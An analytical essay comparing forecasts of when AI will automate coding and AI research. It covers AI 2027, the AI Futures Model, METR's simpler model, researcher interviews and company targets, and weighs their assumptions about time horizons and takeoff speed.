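All these dates depend on a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, which in turn depends on progress in long-horizon agency. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% success rate on METR's 15-minute tasks. They expected the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% success to double every 4.5 months, and estimated when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder.

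Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months of working time. Eli Lifland thought it would need six months on real work, but ten years on METR's tidier tasks. Both gave a 40–45% chance that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the last, even without AI speeding up the research. They reasoned that a person who can manage a one-month project seems to need little extra skill to manage a two-month one. The table shows what these assumptions imply on their own.

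| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | 16 | spring 2031 | spring 2028 |
| Unlimited | infinitely many | never | December 2028 |

In the last column, the doubling times add up to 45 months, so the curve reaches even an infinite horizon by the end of 2028. The shape of the curve therefore affects the forecast date more than the disagreement about how long a horizon the job needs.

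The full calculation added a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted time because AI would speed up research along the way. It gave both Jurkovic and Lifland a median of 2027. After considering a second method and factors outside both models, Jurkovic settled on an overall median of 2028 and Lifland on 2030. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. The scenario's date was early by any of these estimates.

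In May 2025, Lifland moved the result of the horizon method to 2029. In December, the forecasters disclosed a bug that gave partly capable AI too much credit for speeding up research. In one example, AI halfway to a superhuman coder made progress 3.06 times as fast instead of the intended 1.87 times. The bug had shifted the median by about nine months.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

At the end of December 2025, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, replaced both supplements. It modelled three stages in one calculation: AI first automates coding, then acquires research taste, and finally improves itself without human researchers. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Two of the five years of delay came from expecting AI to help less before it could do all the coding.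 The rest came in roughly equal parts from slower growth in time horizons, slower growth in chips and staff, and the need for chips to run experiments.

The new model also had a slower median takeoff. Its takeoff speed depends on whether AI's research taste improves quickly enough to offset ideas getting harder to find. In the 2025 calculation, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 30% less time than the last. In the new model's median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last if taste was the only thing improving, although doublings still got faster in 38% of simulations. Lifland gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within one year of AI that can automate all of a company's coding, and a 60% chance of arriving within three.

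In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario. At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July. Such averages can hide a large miss. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, AI was adding only 17% as much to the speed of research as they had predicted. Benchmark scores and data centre construction had done much better relative to the predictions. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later overtook it.

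The forecasters' own dates have moved in both directions, as these medians show:

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | about early 2031 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

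The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is a later and harder milestone, so the forecasts have moved earlier by more years than the table shows.

In August the forecasters began to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up a company's engineers. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made them twice as fast and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. He also assumed that the gain, meaning the speed-up multiple minus 1, doubled every five months. The gain takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which leads to mid-2028. The calculation avoids METR's benchmark but needs a reliable figure for the present speed-up,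 and much of the evidence for that came from surveys of Anthropic's staff.

### The November revision

The largest change came five days after METR published its report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's estimates that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

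In their supporting calculations, extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI leads or does gave late 2027, and the staff's own productivity estimates gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from running the AI Futures Model many times and keeping only the runs that matched the 1.7. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

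Keeping only the matching runs treats the 1.7 as a fact, although METR's range for the whole speed-up, including the part not due to AI, runs from 1.3 to 3. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would report about 1.7 in 80% of cases when the real effect was that large and in 10% of cases when it was smaller. If the chance of so large an effect was 4% beforehand, it rises to only 25% after the report. A result so unlikely under the model could mean either that AI is ahead of schedule or that the measurement is too high. The 4% may itself have been a mistake, and Lifland and colleagues do look for reasons why their model was wrong. The supporting calculations don't settle which explanation is right, since several also use Anthropic's figures.

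The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He favors flexible plans because small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

### METR's simpler model as a check

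Thomas Kwa of METR built a smaller model because the AI Futures Model was so sensitive to the shape of the horizon curve. Changing the setting that controls whether doublings get easier could move its automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents Kwa's version, which has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It has two equations:

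dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI can do half of all the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ describe the returns to labour and compute, and β describes how quickly software gets harder to improve. E is the effective compute (C × S) at which AI can do half the tasks, and v controls how quickly automation increases as effective compute grows.

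Kwa guessed that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. To go from half the tasks to 99% of them, effective compute must grow by a factor of 99^(1/v), which is about 1,000 at the low end and 240 million at the high end. In Kwa's model, software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If that pace held, the growth would take 2.7 years at the low end and 7.5 at the high end. The dates are most sensitive to 1/v and β.

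The median date for 99% automation is 2032, and in most runs research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035, even though Kwa chose cautious assumptions: AI never automates everything, people remain the bottleneck, and no separate improvement in taste sets off a faster loop. The result therefore doesn't depend on an accelerating horizon curve, which strongly influenced *AI 2027*. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

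The check is only partly independent, since Kwa based the model on the AI Futures Model. Kwa also used educated guesses for the parameters and spent about 15 hours on the work. The model doesn't forecast how fast takeoff would be after full automation, and Kwa notes that superhuman taste could make it faster than the model suggests.

### What 25 researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities and five worked elsewhere. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, how *AI 2027* compared with what the researchers expected, whether they expected an intelligence explosion and what signs would come first. They also asked about secrecy, risks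 and regulation, but did not ask the researchers to give dates.

Seventeen researchers described a similar path, in which AI masters coding and gradually moves on to research. They disagreed about the second step. Most company researchers thought steady improvements would be enough, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Fifteen people distinguished carrying out research from having or judging ideas, and both optimists and sceptics often expected ideas to be harder. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

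One company researcher offered a way to calculate a date. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would reach 40 hours after about five more doublings, in spring 2027. METR's figure of 27 hours in November 2026 is slightly ahead of that pace.

The sample can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, looked for people who had published on self-improvement, and found ten participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The split between companies and universities is hard to interpret. Company researchers see new models first, but people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies want to impress investors. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and makes it risky for their careers to talk about an intelligence explosion.

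### Company targets and other dated predictions

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern and aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It did not give a probability of meeting this target or say how fast progress would be afterwards. Whether it meets the target also depends heavily on what counts as an automated AI researcher, because a system that completes assigned projects well could arrive long before one that chooses the company's research direction.

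Chan and colleagues extrapolate that by mid-2028, AI systems will complete research projects that take months. METR's latest figures suggest a similar date. Going from a horizon of 27 hours to one of three working months takes about four doublings. That would happen by early 2028 at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or by early 2029 at the long-run pace of 196 days. But METR's horizon is for a 50% success rate on tasks that a computer can mark. If AI performance on real research continues to trail the benchmark by a year or more, companies would get useful months-long projects that much later.

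Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, moved his estimate for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). One of his reasons was TasteVal, a test in which AI systems and 24 human experts design experiments and interpret the results on eight AI development tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost, and the measured skill had been doubling roughly every three months since December 2025. AI's research judgement looks better on TasteVal than it did on the earlier tests of taste, but TasteVal supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether AI can choose one worth working on.

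Anthropic had also predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but argues that it is unlikely to come true and that Anthropic should have predicted intermediate steps that people could check.

### Doubts about the date and the speed

Naam found a gap between benchmark horizons and real work at OpenAI and Google, which is a good reason to expect later dates. But the gap isn't evidence about how fast progress would be if agents eventually became reliable, so the case for slow progress after that point depends on Naam's separate argument about diminishing returns.

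Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* considers what it would take to make research 2,500 times as fast, a little beyond the last milestone in *AI 2027*. An AI that chose experiments ten times as well as people and learned five times as much from each would make research 50 times as fast. Another factor of 50 would have to come from other savings, such as avoiding bugs and running smaller experiments. These gains could in principle multiply, but they overlap, because an AI that already chooses excellent experiments has fewer wasted ones to eliminate. A shortage of chips could also limit several of the gains at once.

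Some of the most alarming predictions now come from people who once argued for a gradual takeoff. In November 2026, Paul Christiano saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of somebody overthrowing the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls a date that early an outlier. Most people in AI safety who fear such outcomes still think they are more likely to be a few years away. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion said METR's redacted report was "missing too much" to be convincing.

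### Dates and speeds compared

Forecasts that agree about when AI will take over research can still disagree about what happens next.

| Forecast | When the gap closes | Speed afterwards | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | March 2027 for coding | about a year to superintelligence | shape of the horizon curve for the date; human time for the last steps for the speed |
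| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | about 2032 for coding | 60% chance of superintelligence within three years | how quickly research taste improves |
| METR, February 2026 | 2032 for 99% of AI research | not modelled | how much automation each gain in capability brings |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | mid-2028 for months-long projects | ten times today's pace after about 1.5 years of full automation | continued growth in task length; returns to research staying above 1 |
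| OpenAI, September 2026 | March 2028 (a target) | none given | what counts as an automated researcher |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 2027 for all AI research | 35–65% chance of automating white-collar work before 2028 | METR's estimate of AI's effect at Anthropic |
| Naam, autumn 2026 | no date | no runaway loop without a conceptual breakthrough | diminishing returns to more AI labour |

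The rows describe more than one event. Someone could accept both OpenAI's date for an automated researcher and Naam's view of what follows, because a company can automate its research and still find each improvement harder than the last.

Forecasters have also found it easier to revise their dates than their estimates of takeoff speed. Time horizons, staff surveys and benchmark scores change every few months, and each can shift a forecast of when AI will take over. Estimates of speed depend much more on the choice of model, because nobody has observed fully automated research. In December 2025 Kokotajlo trusted the AI Futures Model less on takeoff than on timelines, and he expected arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more over the next year than new measurements. METR's Anthropic report has since provided a measurement, but for a company where people still direct the research.
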